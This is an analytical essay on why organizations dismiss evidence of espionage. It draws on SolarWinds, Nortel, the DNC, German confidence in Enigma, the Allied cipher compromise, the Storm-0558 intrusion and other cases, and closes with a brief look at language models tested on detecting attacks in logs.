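SolarWinds was in the best position to connect cases like these, because some customers who suspected Orion reported it to the company. Most of what the public knows about its reaction comes from a lawsuit. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the company and its head of security, Tim Brown, for misleading investors. The account below comes from the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) and consists of allegations that never went to trial.

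According to the complaint, a government agency told SolarWinds in June 2020 that its trial copy of Orion was contacting websites for no known purpose. (The complaint doesn't name the agency, but it quotes Brown calling it "DOJ" in testimony.) SolarWinds traced the traffic to a component of Orion called the BusinessLayer, which was trying to send out information about the agency's network. On June 18 an employee worried in a chat that there were "other cases like this but unnoticed", and a colleague agreed. Brown called the incident "very concerning" and thought that the attacker might already have been inside the agency's network, or that somebody might have been studying Orion for use in larger attacks.

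SolarWinds rated the incident 0 on a scale from 0 to 3. The company's plan required at least a 2 if other customers were vulnerable to the same attack, and a 2 would have meant telling the chief executive.

In October a customer that the complaint calls Cybersecurity Firm B reported that the BusinessLayer had contacted a website and downloaded a malicious file. Several employees noticed that this resembled the agency's case. When Firm B asked on a call whether SolarWinds had ever seen Orion do this, an employee said it had not, then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied." SolarWinds told Firm B that it believed the cause was a known issue and that Firm B had failed to install a patch. Firm B wrote back that this looked like an unknown vulnerability. SolarWinds rated the incident 0 again, on the grounds that it affected only one customer.

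If this is accurate, SolarWinds staff explained away evidence and also deliberately denied the earlier case. They may have sincerely believed that the missing patch was to blame, but it did not explain why the same component had misbehaved at the agency. In June, Brown could reasonably regard the agency's case as unique. By November his staff had a second case, and it no longer made sense to treat each as one customer's problem.

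The complaint also alleges that between December 2019 and December 2020 the intruders copied about 7 million emails from more than 70 SolarWinds employees, including some in the security group. The intruders may have been able to read about the inquiry into their own activity. They removed the backdoor from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020, the same month the agency reported its suspicions, though the timing could be a coincidence.

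In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. The rejected claims included those about the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024). The claims about a security statement on its website survived. The judge also dismissed every claim about what SolarWinds told investors after the attack, because he thought these claims relied on hindsight and speculation, as National Law Review's *Judge Dismisses Most SEC Case Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* reports. On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the remaining claims, and it cannot bring the case again. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC described this only as an exercise of its discretion.

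None of this settles what happened in 2020. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would break the law. The quoted messages are probably genuine, since SolarWinds could check them against its own records, but the SEC chose which ones to quote. The company's chief executive said his team had "acted with integrity throughout".

### Nortel and the Democratic National Committee

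At Nortel, one employee apparently understood the evidence, unlike those who saw it in the Orion cases, but couldn't persuade the company. Nortel was a Canadian maker of telephone equipment that went bankrupt in 2009. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2012 that intruders had been reading Nortel's documents since at least 2000, using passwords stolen from seven executives, including the chief executive. Nortel discovered the intrusion in 2004. Brian Shields, who led the internal investigation, told the newspaper that the company changed the seven passwords but did little else, and that he kept finding signs of the intruders for years afterwards.

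A former chief executive told the Journal that the people who looked into the matter had not considered it a real issue. The company treated the problem as only seven stolen passwords. Changing them was a reasonable first step, but intruders who have spent four years inside a network probably have other ways back in. Much of the story rests on the account of Shields, who had an obvious interest in having been right. Still, the former chief executive's comment fits Shields' claim that his superiors did not take the intrusion seriously.

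In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the national organization of the US Democratic Party, to say that a Russian group had broken into at least one of its computers. The switchboard put him through to the help desk, where a contractor looked briefly through the logs and found nothing. The agent kept calling, but the contractor did not return the calls, partly because he wasn't sure the man was really from the FBI. In November the agent reported that a DNC computer was sending data to Russia. The New York Times described the episode in December 2016.

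The contractor was sensible to doubt the first call, because criminals do impersonate police officers on the phone. But he could have checked in ten minutes by calling the FBI's public number and asking for the agent. The FBI could also have sent somebody to the DNC's office, which was nearby. DNC staff did meet the agent in early 2016 and accepted that he was genuine, but they found the intruders only after installing better monitoring tools in April, about seven months after the first call. By then a second Russian group had also broken in, and the emails it took became public during the presidential campaign.

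The group in the FBI's warning was the one that Mandiant calls APT29, which went on to carry out the SolarWinds compromise.

### Two weak signs

Sensible people explain away real alarms mainly because most alarms are false. Suppose one anomaly in 1,000 comes from an intrusion, so the odds are 1 to 999. An analyst then finds a sign, such as a server contacting an unfamiliar address, that is 50 times more likely if there is an intrusion than if there isn't. The odds become 50 to 999, which is about a 5% chance of an intrusion, so an analyst who closes the case will be right about 19 times out of 20.

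If a second sign turns up that is independent of the first and also 50 times more likely with an intrusion than without one, the odds of an intrusion rise to 50 × 50 to 999. That is a probability of 2,500 / 3,499, or about 71%, which is high enough that almost any security team would investigate.

But if one analyst reviews the first sign on Monday and a different analyst reviews the second on Thursday, each sees a 5% chance of espionage and closes the case. Neither has made a mistake, given the evidence they had.

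The calculation depends heavily on the signs being independent. A weekend software upgrade could make a server both contact a new address and restart at an odd hour, so the two together would be much weaker evidence of an intrusion. If, given the first sign, the second is only five times more likely with an intrusion than without one, the chance of an intrusion is 20% instead of 71%. The signs also have to be evidence for the same suspicion. Two reports from unrelated customers gave SolarWinds strong evidence that something was wrong with Orion, but an innocent cause, such as a bug, could have explained both.

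SolarWinds' rating system, as the SEC describes it, led staff to close cases in this way. They scored each report by its effect on one customer, so neither report reached the chief executive. The company allegedly had other unexplained signs as well. In the first half of 2020, attackers got into at least nine firms that managed other companies' computers with SolarWinds products, using correct passwords on the first try every time. In March an attacker used a list of 19,000 SolarWinds customers. SolarWinds never found out where the passwords or the list had come from. The complaint doesn't attribute these incidents to the Orion intruders, who may not have been responsible. But the Orion intruders were inside SolarWinds' network at the time, and each incident was a possible sign that someone was there.

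### Suppliers, costs and careers

A customer who suspects a product usually asks its supplier. The supplier knows the code best, but it may have looked in the wrong place, and it has an interest in the answer. The Justice Department seems to have given SolarWinds' reply a lot of weight. Firm B instead told SolarWinds that its explanation was probably wrong. But Firm B still depended on SolarWinds for help, unless it was prepared to analyze Orion's code itself, as FireEye later did.

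Confirming a breach can also be expensive. Orion brought in 45% of SolarWinds' revenue in the first nine months of 2020, according to the SEC. If Orion was compromised, the company would have to warn thousands of customers and possibly stop selling its main product. Security issues had already "outstripped the capacity" of its engineering teams to fix them, according to a form from September 2020. Even when acting in good faith, people tend to ask for more proof of a conclusion that would seriously hurt them than of one with few consequences, such as a missing patch.

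Career concerns can push an analyst in the same direction. An analyst who escalates every alarm that has a 5% chance of being real will raise about 20 false ones for each intrusion they find. Even if they judge the odds perfectly, their colleagues will mostly remember the false alarms.

Legal risk has a less certain effect. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC's case would "weaponize" honest internal assessments and discourage security chiefs from writing down weaknesses. This seems plausible, since much of the complaint consists of messages in which employees raised concerns, as a security team should. If staff stop writing such messages, nobody can later connect one warning with another. But the prospect of a lawsuit also gives a company a reason to investigate properly, and the end of the case has probably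 weakened both effects.

### When dismissing an alarm is right

The best argument for dismissing evidence of espionage is that no organization has the resources to investigate everything. After FireEye's announcement, Palo Alto Networks spent 2,500 hours checking that its systems were safe, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Should Have Been More ‘Vigilant’*. That is more than a year of work for one person, even though the company already knew what to look for.

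Suppose many organizations together have 100,000 anomalies, 100 of which come from intrusions, and that two independent signs each appear in 50% of the intrusions and 1% of the innocent cases, which gives the same ratio of 50. If every full investigation takes 2,500 hours and always finds an intrusion when there is one, the possible rules compare as follows.

| Which anomalies get a full investigation | Investigations | Intrusions found | Hours |
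| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 100,000 | 100 | 250 million |
| Those with at least one sign | 2,063 | 75 | 5.2 million |
| Those with both signs | 35 | 25 | 87,500 |
| Those with at least one sign that also fail a one-hour check | 174 | 75 | 437,000 |

The defense clearly holds against the first rule and has some force against the second, which takes nearly 70,000 hours for each intrusion found. Waiting for both signs is very efficient but misses three-quarters of the intrusions, so combining evidence does not solve the problem by itself.

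The last row optimistically assumes that a quick check clears 95% of the innocent cases and never clears a real intrusion. Even so, it shows that the argument for dismissing evidence is weakest where it assumes an organization must either investigate fully or close the case. A quick test can often separate the likely explanations. FireEye, for example, called the employee whose account had a second phone.

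The defense also leaves out how much the organization stands to lose. At an assumed $100 an hour, a 2,500-hour investigation costs $250,000. If the chance of an intrusion is 5%, the investigation is worth it when catching the intruder would prevent more than about $5 million in harm. An intrusion on a stray laptop usually wouldn't do that much harm. But when a product runs on the networks of thousands of companies and government agencies, a single sign with a 5% chance of being an intrusion would have been enough to justify the full investigation.

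Simple tests were available in several of these cases. The DNC's contractor could have phoned the FBI, and Volexity could have emailed SolarWinds. According to the SEC, SolarWinds had traced the strange traffic by the summer of 2020 to the BusinessLayer, the component where FireEye later found the backdoor. FireEye had 3,500 executable files to search, but SolarWinds could have started by comparing that one with its own source code.

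## Why Germany kept trusting Enigma

An organization can investigate a suspicion several times and still explain it away. Between 1941 and 1944 the German navy investigated at least four times whether the Allies were reading its radio messages. The Allies were reading them for most of that period, but the navy never realized it.

The navy enciphered its messages with Enigma, a machine that looked like a typewriter with lamps. When a clerk typed a letter, current ran through a plugboard that swapped letters in pairs, then through a row of rotating wheels, and lit up the letter to send. The wheels moved each time the clerk typed a letter, so the machine could encipher the same letter differently at different points in a message. A clerk with an identical machine could reverse the process by using the same settings, known as the key. The settings came from a secret list and usually changed every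 day.

Polish mathematicians learned to read the German military's Enigma messages in the 1930s and shared their methods with Britain and France. Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park, later joined by Americans, then read Enigma messages on a huge scale and called the resulting intelligence Ultra. The historian R. A. Ratcliff reports in *Delusions of Intelligence* that Bletchley worked on more than 100,000 messages in March 1944, not counting naval ones, and solved the keys for over half of them.

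### The inquiries

| Date | What prompted the inquiry | Who investigated | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1939–40 | Decrypted German messages among captured Polish papers | Army and armed forces high commands | One weak procedure, which they corrected |
| September–October 1941 | Convoys avoiding U-boats, and a British submarine at a secret meeting point | Naval War Staff | Cipher safe |
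| February 1943 | New suspicions from the U-boat command | Naval War Staff | Cipher safe; radar was the problem |
| August 1943 | Allied forces at U-boat meeting points, and a spy's warning | Naval high command | Unresolved; radar or treason more likely |
| 1943–44 | Polish prisoners who said they had read Enigma | Army high command | True before the war, but no current threat |
| March–April 1944 | Loss of two supply ships | Naval high command | The Allies could have found the ships without reading messages |
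| 1944 | A study of Enigma's security | A junior officer, Lieutenant Frowein | An enemy who could guess 50 letters of a message could find the key |

Ratcliff writes that the many German investigations all certified the ciphers as secure. Frowein's study seems to be an exception, but the navy ordered new wheels too late to make a difference.

The army had the best evidence at the start. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified study from the US National Security Agency, reports that captured Polish codebreakers said in 1939 that they had broken Enigma, though the Germans never learned how. German analysts looked for a weakness and found that clerks were enciphering the starting position of each message twice. An enemy could exploit the repetition with a special machine or a long run on punch-card equipment. The analysts doubted that the Poles had gone to so much trouble, but the Poles had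 built such a machine. In 1940 the Germans stopped the repetition and increased the number of letter pairs on the plugboard from six to ten, then considered the matter closed.

The navy's main inquiry came in the autumn of 1941. According to the Naval Submarine League's digest of a 1985 article by the historian Timothy Mulligan, Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, had noticed convoys avoiding his patrol lines. On September 19 the Naval War Staff assured him that a penetration of the cipher "does not come into question", but it opened a full investigation. Nine days later he learned that a British submarine had surprised two U-boats at a refueling point in the Cape Verde Islands. He told the staff that somebody had either compromised the ciphers or committed treason.

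The investigators' report of October 24 considered four cases:

- A British message from September 6 showed surprising knowledge of U-boats heading south under radio silence. The investigators pointed out that the boats had radioed their positions earlier, west of Spain, and that one had sunk a tanker on the way.
- One U-boat had named the refueling bay in a message before the British submarine appeared there. The investigators thought a real trap would have involved more than one submarine, so this one was probably just scouting.
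- The British had captured a supply ship and a U-boat, U-570, and might have an Enigma machine. But both crews had had time to destroy the most important codebooks, and U-570's code table ran only to the end of October.
- British orders for shipping near the equator seemed to reflect knowledge of German patrols. The investigators credited sightings and direction finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal from several places.

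None of these explanations is silly, but the investigators judged each case separately. If each of the four incidents was only twice as likely with a broken cipher as with a safe one, together they multiplied the odds of a broken cipher by 16, assuming they were independent. In the month of the report, all 15 Allied convoys evaded the U-boats, and the British were reading the U-boats' messages about 26 hours after transmission.

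In February 1943 Dönitz asked again whether the messages were secure, and was again told that they were. His U-boats' great success against convoys in March convinced him. This was poor evidence, because an enemy can read every message and still lose a battle. After heavy losses in May he withdrew most of his boats from the North Atlantic, but he blamed the losses on radar. The navy dismissed persistent rumors that its cipher was broken as Allied propaganda aimed at its crews.

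In August 1943 the German navy noticed that Allied forces had turned up at every U-boat meeting point within about a week. Around the same time, an agent in the United States reported that the Americans could read U-boat messages. A war diary entry from August 10 called this "very improbable" but recorded that a careful check was under way. The navy later conceded that the enemy had almost certainly read its messages for a short time that year. It believed this had been possible only because somebody had captured or betrayed a complete set of keys.

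The last alarm came after Germany lost two supply ships, the Charlotte Schliemann and the Brake, within a month in the remote Indian Ocean. A U-boat captain who watched the Brake sink radioed that the enemy had presumably "systematically compromised" the refueling meetings. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a US Navy history based largely on decrypted messages, describes the emergency changes Germany introduced within 48 hours. An exhaustive investigation then apparently concluded that the enemy could have located both ships through direction finding and analysis of radio traffic.

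### Three true premises

The reasoning behind these verdicts was roughly:

1. Enigma has so many possible settings that nobody can find the right one by searching.
2. A captured key soon expires.
3. Spies, radar, direction finding or air reconnaissance can explain the losses.

So, the navy concluded, the Allies were not reading Enigma regularly.

The first premise is correct. The army's machine used three wheels from a set of five, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 arrangements. The wheels had 26³ = 17,576 combinations of starting positions, and there are about 151 million million ways to connect ten pairs of letters on the plugboard. In total that makes

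60 × 17,576 × 1.51 × 10^14 ≈ 1.6 × 10^20 settings.

A machine that tried a million of them every second would need about five million years.

But nearly all of that huge number comes from the plugboard, and Bletchley did not have to try every plugboard setting. If codebreakers could guess a phrase in a message, a wrong wheel setting usually led to a contradiction, such as one letter having two different partners on the plugboard. Bletchley's machines, called bombes, looked for these contradictions, so they only had to go through the 60 × 17,576 wheel settings, or about a million. Ratcliff (2003), in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, blames the Germans' error on "neglecting the practical mathematics of cipher machines".

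The codebreakers could also get the Germans to send predictable phrases. The website Cipher Machines and Cryptology says British aircraft laid mines in chosen places so that the Germans would report them. The Germans often sent such reports both in Enigma and in a simpler shipyard cipher that Bletchley could read, so the codebreakers had the wording of the Enigma version.

German experts knew that Enigma could be attacked with a large amount of punch-card machinery, but doubted that anyone would build it. Then an Allied prisoner in North Africa told them that the British and Americans had a very large joint "park" of punch-card equipment, but nobody followed this up. Meyer thinks "park" was a garbled reference to Bletchley Park.

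The second premise is also true, and it was a good reason not to panic over one lost U-boat. But it only covers what an enemy can read from a single capture, not what an enemy can read by working out each new key. In March 1944, for example, the navy sent U-boats special settings based on their crew members' service numbers. These would have helped against someone with a stolen list of keys, but they were not designed to stop codebreakers.

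The third premise was true of many individual losses. Allied radar and direction finding were very good, and Allied agents did report on German ships. Germany's mistake was to treat a possible explanation as the actual one. Direction finding was especially hard to rule out, because a U-boat reporting its position in Enigma sent a radio signal that the Allies could locate.

The navy could have tested the explanations against each other. It could have sent an Enigma message, known to only a few officers, arranging a meeting that no U-boat would attend. A silent observer could then have watched the spot from a distance. If Allied forces had appeared, direction finding could not have explained it, because no U-boat would have mentioned the place in a signal. The Allies might have ignored one such message, so the navy would have needed to repeat the test. U-boats reported Allied forces at 21 of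 the 48 main meetings held between September 1943 and March 1944. If the Allies had come to false meetings at the same rate, the chance of their ignoring five in a row would have been (27/48)^5, or about 6%. Some of the 21 encounters were probably accidental, so the navy might have needed more than five tests, but each would have been a very small burden compared with the loss of a supply ship.

### Who did the investigating

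The communications service responsible for the navy's codes also assessed whether they were safe. Its head, Admiral Erhard Maertens, told Dönitz that the leaks were elsewhere. Dönitz accepted this in his war diary, "with the exception of two or three doubtful cases", as quoted by Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

Wilhelm Fenner, a senior official in the cipher service of the armed forces high command, had helped develop Enigma's plugboard. He thought the Poles might occasionally have read a message under favorable conditions, and even after the war he would not state as a fact that they had broken the machine. He never saw the captured Polish documents, because an army officer on bad terms with him kept them.

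Fenner may have judged his evidence honestly. But people who have spent years improving a machine are likely to look first for weaknesses they have already considered, and admitting that it had failed would reflect badly on them. Ratcliff finds in *Search for Security* that the naval investigators used flawed methods and refused to take rather obvious signs seriously.

The military services also did not allow Germany's cipher experts to monitor real German traffic, so the experts evaluated Enigma as if operators followed the manual. They did not see the stock phrases and lazy habits that Bletchley based its guesses on. After years of reading the messages, the Poles knew more than the German experts about how German clerks used Enigma.

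The evidence was also scattered. Meyer writes that the navy apparently didn't know about the Polish success, and that the armed forces high command didn't know about the agent's warning from America. But he also cites a report that naval representatives attended some interrogations of Polish codebreakers, so a few people in the navy may have known. Nobody seems to have connected the Polish confession, the agent's warning and the disturbed meetings.

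In 1944 an outside review did find fault with the navy's Enigma procedures. The army's cipher experts called them "totally inadequate from the point of view of security". But the army kept using its own Enigma, so an independent review wasn't enough by itself to end German trust in the machine.

### How the Allies supplied other explanations

The Allies knew that using Ultra could reveal it. Before attacking a U-boat located through a decrypted message, they often sent an aircraft to "discover" it. The crew reported the aircraft, which gave German headquarters an explanation for the attack. Because the crew really had seen an aircraft, even careful questioning of survivors would not have shown that the sighting was staged.

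They did not always follow this rule. The attacks on meeting points in 1943 and 1944 often had no cover, which is why they caused the most serious alarms. Meyer thinks the secret only narrowly survived.

Cover could also involve reassuring the Germans about a capture. In December 1941 Dönitz reported that a "special source" had confirmed that the captured U-570's cipher material was destroyed. The information may have come from prisoners' coded letters home, but the digest of Mulligan's article says British intelligence might have let it through or even supplied it.

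At first Britain credited some of its decrypts to an invented spy called Boniface, which also kept its own officers from learning the source. But commanders did not fully trust reports from spies, so the Allies eventually had to tell them about Enigma to get them to act on the intelligence.

Germany disguised its own decrypts, so it should have been able to guess that the Allies were doing the same. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, reports from the B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service, carried a warning that officers could pass on their contents only in urgent cases "and in an altered form". The navy's investigators therefore had an example in their own navy of codebreakers reading an enemy's cipher without the enemy finding out.

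One Allied slip shows how well the alternative explanations worked. In March 1944 the B-Dienst decrypted an American estimate of a U-boat's position, which the Americans had taken from one of the boat's own Enigma messages. German headquarters asked the captain whether anyone had seen him, and he could report only sightings by neutrals, weeks earlier. The estimate was very accurate, but he had used his radio on March 24, so direction finding could have explained it.

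### Dönitz's doubts and the fourth wheel

Dönitz never fully accepted the reassurances, and his doubts led the navy to improve its security. In October 1941 it began moving the Atlantic U-boats to a separate cipher key, Triton, and limited the number of offices with access. In early 1942 it gave the boats an Enigma with a fourth wheel. After that, the Allies could not read U-boat traffic until mid-December.

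The fourth wheel was an effective defense, though the Germans added it without understanding the attack. It multiplied the number of settings by only 26, whereas the extra plugboard pairs of 1940 had multiplied it by about 1,500. Judged by the number of settings, as in the first premise, the plugboard change was far more important. But the bombes had to go through the wheel positions and didn't need to try plugboard settings one by one, so the fourth wheel hindered the codebreakers more.

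The change was also an accidental test of whether the Allies were reading the messages. If they were, convoys should have become easier to find in 1942 and harder again in 1943. The result would have been difficult to interpret, because America entered the war and Allied radar improved in the same period.

Meyer argues that from 1943 onward the Germans acted as if they knew a large, mechanized organization was attacking Enigma. In late 1942, the air force's chief signal officer had already called Enigma only partly secure and banned sending operational orders by radio. German forces also divided their traffic among more keys and sent important information by cable or courier when they could.

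Not everyone in Germany trusted Enigma blindly, but most of the security measures targeted traitors and captured keys, and the machine stayed in use. By February 1943 a factory was ready to produce a wheel with adjustable notches, which would have changed how the other wheels moved. Officials delayed it because they still considered Enigma secure. Germany later ordered 12,000 of these wheels, which were nearly finished when the war ended. According to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), Germany's wartime code makers did not accept that the Allies had broken Enigma until Britain announced it in 1974.

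### Britain's own broken cipher

Britain and the United States made a similar mistake with Naval Cypher No. 3, which they used to direct Atlantic convoys. Clerks replaced words with number groups from a codebook, then disguised those groups using a second table. If two messages used the same part of the table, codebreakers could compare them. The Germans could usually read parts of messages once three overlapped. With a table of 15,000 groups, 45,000 groups of traffic produced an average of three overlapping messages at each point in the table.

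The British knew that the cipher was overloaded. The Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* (1945) says that by April 1943 a new codebook was long overdue, but that no edition could be spared. The Admiralty had shortened the life of the tables to 15 days in September 1942 and to 10 in February 1943, but the load remained too heavy. In May the Admiralty asked the Americans to use standard British ciphers on escort ships, but they refused.

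The Allies had warnings too. On the night of February 18, 1943, three groups of U-boats suddenly moved toward a convoy that had just changed course. *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking unit, OP-20-G, says the unit sent a memo about its fears on February 26 but could not prove them, partly because it didn't have the convoy messages that the Germans might have read. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, another US Navy history, says the British had recorded earlier cases without acting on them. It also describes a "natural reluctance" to order expensive changes without conclusive proof.

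Decrypted German orders provided the proof in May. One gave a convoy's position as 43°57' north, 48°25' west, with a speed of 9.3 knots. An Allied message had reported 43°56' north, 48°27' west and 9.5 knots for the same time. Naval commanders accepted the evidence, and the Allies replaced the cipher on June 10, 104 days after the February memo. The Germans also read some messages sent in the replacement cipher, and OP-20-G confirmed two cases that autumn.

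The Allies had the same reasons as the Germans to delay changing their ciphers, including the difficulty of the change, scattered records and other plausible explanations for what they saw. They did better largely because they were reading Enigma and could compare German orders with Allied messages. Without that, they would have had little more evidence than U-boats turning up in suspicious places, much as Dönitz had little more than the suspicious movements of Allied convoys.

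## How hidden intrusions come to light

The Allies read the orders Germany sent to its U-boats, which proved that Germany had broken their convoy cipher. Few victims can read an intruder's messages like that. In about half of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim noticed the intruder without outside help, and the other victims learned of it from outsiders. Hidden intrusions come to light in six main ways.

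| Route | What it requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An internal alert | A record of what the intruder did, a rule that picks it out, and somebody who follows it up | FireEye's alert about a second phone |
| A deliberate search | Records that go back far enough, and some idea of what to look for | Companies that scanned their backups for BRICKSTORM |
| Notice from another victim or a security firm | Somebody else who finds the same intruder and passes the news on | SolarWinds, which heard about its backdoor from FireEye |
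| Notice from an intelligence service | Access to the intruder's own computers or messages, and a willingness to reveal it | The US State Department in 2014 |
| A defector or a leak | A person on the thief's side who knows about the theft and wants to tell | Soviet technology theft, documented in 1981 |
| The stolen material appears or is used | A thief who publishes or uses it where the victim can see | The CIA's hacking tools in 2017 |

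### The State Department's own rule

In May 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading US officials' email on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2023) first reported about 25 affected organizations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigates major incidents, later counted 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts (*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, 2024). The victims included the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

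The State Department noticed first. On June 15 its security staff saw unusual access to its mail, and the next day a rule nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" raised several alerts. The rule used MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. The staff had worked out which applications normally opened the department's mail and how they behaved, so that they could get an alert when something unusual happened.

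Only customers with a premium license could get this log, and few if any of the other victims had one. CISA's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online*, written with the FBI, says that neither agency knew of any other log that would have revealed the intrusion. CISA also re-enacted the theft and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided generating these records. Microsoft has since opened the log to customers with cheaper licenses, though the forum post *Enable the MailItemsAccessed Event for Exchange Online Mailboxes* (TonyRedmond, 2023) warned that they might have to change their settings to get it.

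The staff could easily have dismissed the alerts, like the 3 a.m. login at the invented engine company, because the activity might have been normal and the rule had raised false alarms before. They rated the activity as moderate but investigated anyway, called Microsoft the same day, a Friday, and worked through a holiday weekend. By June 19 they knew that an intruder had read six accounts, some of them belonging to people preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing. The department's own rule caught the intruder, although CISA already had a team there searching for intruders as a routine service.

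### What Microsoft missed

Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or hacked somebody's device. Ten days later it discovered that the group was forging login tokens with a secret signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and planned to retire in March 2021. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the mail service checked tokens let it work for company and government accounts too, so the group could open essentially any mailbox on the service.

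Microsoft had missed several chances to notice the intrusion. The forged tokens did not match the way its own system generated tokens, and the Cyber Safety Review Board thought a check for this would probably have stopped or exposed the intrusion. Microsoft also had no alert for old keys that were still active. In 2021 the same group had spent months in Microsoft's corporate network, after Microsoft bought another company and let one of that company's engineers connect a laptop the group had already compromised.

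Nobody outside the group seems to know how it got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and the use of a quantum computer that could break encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the group had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft soon realized it had never found a crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024. When the review ended that month, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had stolen the key, or whether it had taken others.

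Microsoft suspects, without direct evidence, that the group stole the key during the 2021 intrusion. If so, the group had it for about two years before anyone noticed. Microsoft found out only because the group used the key on a customer that had the log and the detection rule needed to notice it.

### Warnings that arrive late or look like spam

The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on June 23 that it was a victim. Microsoft initially said that the group had taken the department's data on June 21, but later logs showed access from June 6. The department could not check for itself because it had no premium license, so Microsoft had not collected the earlier records and could only start logging from then on. A warning from outside lets a victim recognize an intrusion but may not help much in finding out how far it went.

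Victims also have to believe the warning. Some people dismissed Microsoft's messages as possible spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he sensibly changed it without using the link. He only learned that somebody had been in his account when the FBI contacted him a month later. The FBI eventually arranged to notify every account owner it had identified.

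### Dutch intelligence and Cozy Bear

An intelligence service that has broken into the intruders' own network can warn a victim almost immediately. *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, a de Volkskrant investigation, reports that hackers from the Dutch service AIVD broke into a network used by Cozy Bear in the summer of 2014. The network was in a university building near Red Square in Moscow. Cozy Bear, also known as APT29, later tampered with SolarWinds' software. The Dutch hackers also gained access to a security camera and photographed everybody who entered the group's room.

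In November 2014 the Dutch saw the group enter the unclassified part of the US State Department's network and told the Americans which servers it was using to control its malware. US teams spent 24 hours cutting off those servers as the group tried to reconnect. They eventually drove it out, but by then the group had used its access to trick a White House employee into giving up a password.

This account comes from six anonymous American and Dutch sources. The AIVD did not respond to the findings, and AP reported that the Dutch interior minister declined to address them.

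The Dutch access lasted between one and two and a half years, so it had ended by about early 2017. It could not have helped when the same group got into SolarWinds' systems in 2019 or earlier. American officials told reporters that a "western ally" had helped them. The Dutch services were angry about this and became more cautious about sharing intelligence.

### The Farewell documents

A human source exposed a much larger theft. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) describes how the Soviet Union reorganized its technology espionage in 1970 under a new KGB unit, Directorate T. Weiss, who worked on technology policy for the US government, was one of the few officials who suspected a coordinated program. The clues included a 100-member Soviet farming delegation, about a third of whom were known or suspected intelligence officers, and a visitor to Boeing who put glue on his shoes to pick up metal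 samples. When Weiss and his colleagues asked for help, the officials who set intelligence priorities said there was "no evidence" of a grand design and that they had no sources.

In 1981 Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated what Directorate T had stolen, became a volunteer source for French intelligence, code-named Farewell. He handed over 4,000 documents, which named more than 200 officers of the directorate's collection arm and showed that it had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its targets. Western governments then expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources.

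The program took 11 years to document, and its discovery depended on one man whose job gave him access deciding to talk. The Soviet Union executed him in 1983.

### Decoys

A decoy is a file, account or password that has no legitimate purpose, so any use of it suggests an intrusion. A company might leave a file named "admin passwords" on a server and set an alert for anyone who opens it, or list a realistic password in the file and watch for anyone who tries it.

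Microsoft got something similar by accident. After it revoked the stolen key, its own systems no longer used that key to sign tokens, so any new token signed with it had to come from the intruders. The intruders kept trying to use the key, and their attempts helped Microsoft work out how far the intrusion had spread.

Decoys work best against intruders who look around or copy everything. Suppose a company hides 20 decoys among 10,000 files. An intruder who copies 2,000 files at random has an 80% chance of missing any given decoy, and about a 1% chance (0.8^20) of missing all 20. The chance of missing all 20 rises to 67% for an intruder who copies 200 files, and to 99% for one who knows what they want and copies five.

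A decoy alert doesn't prove there is an intruder, because employees get curious and backup programs open everything. Say the company has a 10% chance each year of an intruder who copies 200 files, and an employee opens a decoy by mistake once every five years. The decoys will catch an intruder in about 3% of years and an innocent employee in 20%, so only about one alert in seven is real. But the company gets an alert only about once every four years, so it can investigate each one fully.

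Storm-0558 might well have avoided decoys. It targeted people who worked on relations with China, so a fake official's mailbox would have caught it only if the official was convincing enough to be targeted. An insider may know where the decoys are, and an outsider may find out by reading the security team's documents. A decoy doesn't help if it is on a machine that sends no telemetry.

### Searching with AI

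Analysts don't have time to read most logs, so AI might make deliberate searches easier. The 2025–2026 evidence is mixed and comes from tests rather than real networks.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on logs from 51 scenarios, some with a simulated attack and some without. In one test, the models had to judge whether an alert was real. On logs from a large public dataset, all five models flagged all five attacks. They also flagged many harmless segments, with a false-alarm rate of 8% for GPT-5 and 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

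A company that logs a million lines a day would have 2,500 segments of the length used in the test. At GPT-5's false-alarm rate, those segments would produce about 207 false alarms a day, which would take about 35 hours to check at ten minutes each. Ordinary logs might produce fewer, because half of the harmless scenarios in this part of the test were ones that another detector had already flagged by mistake.

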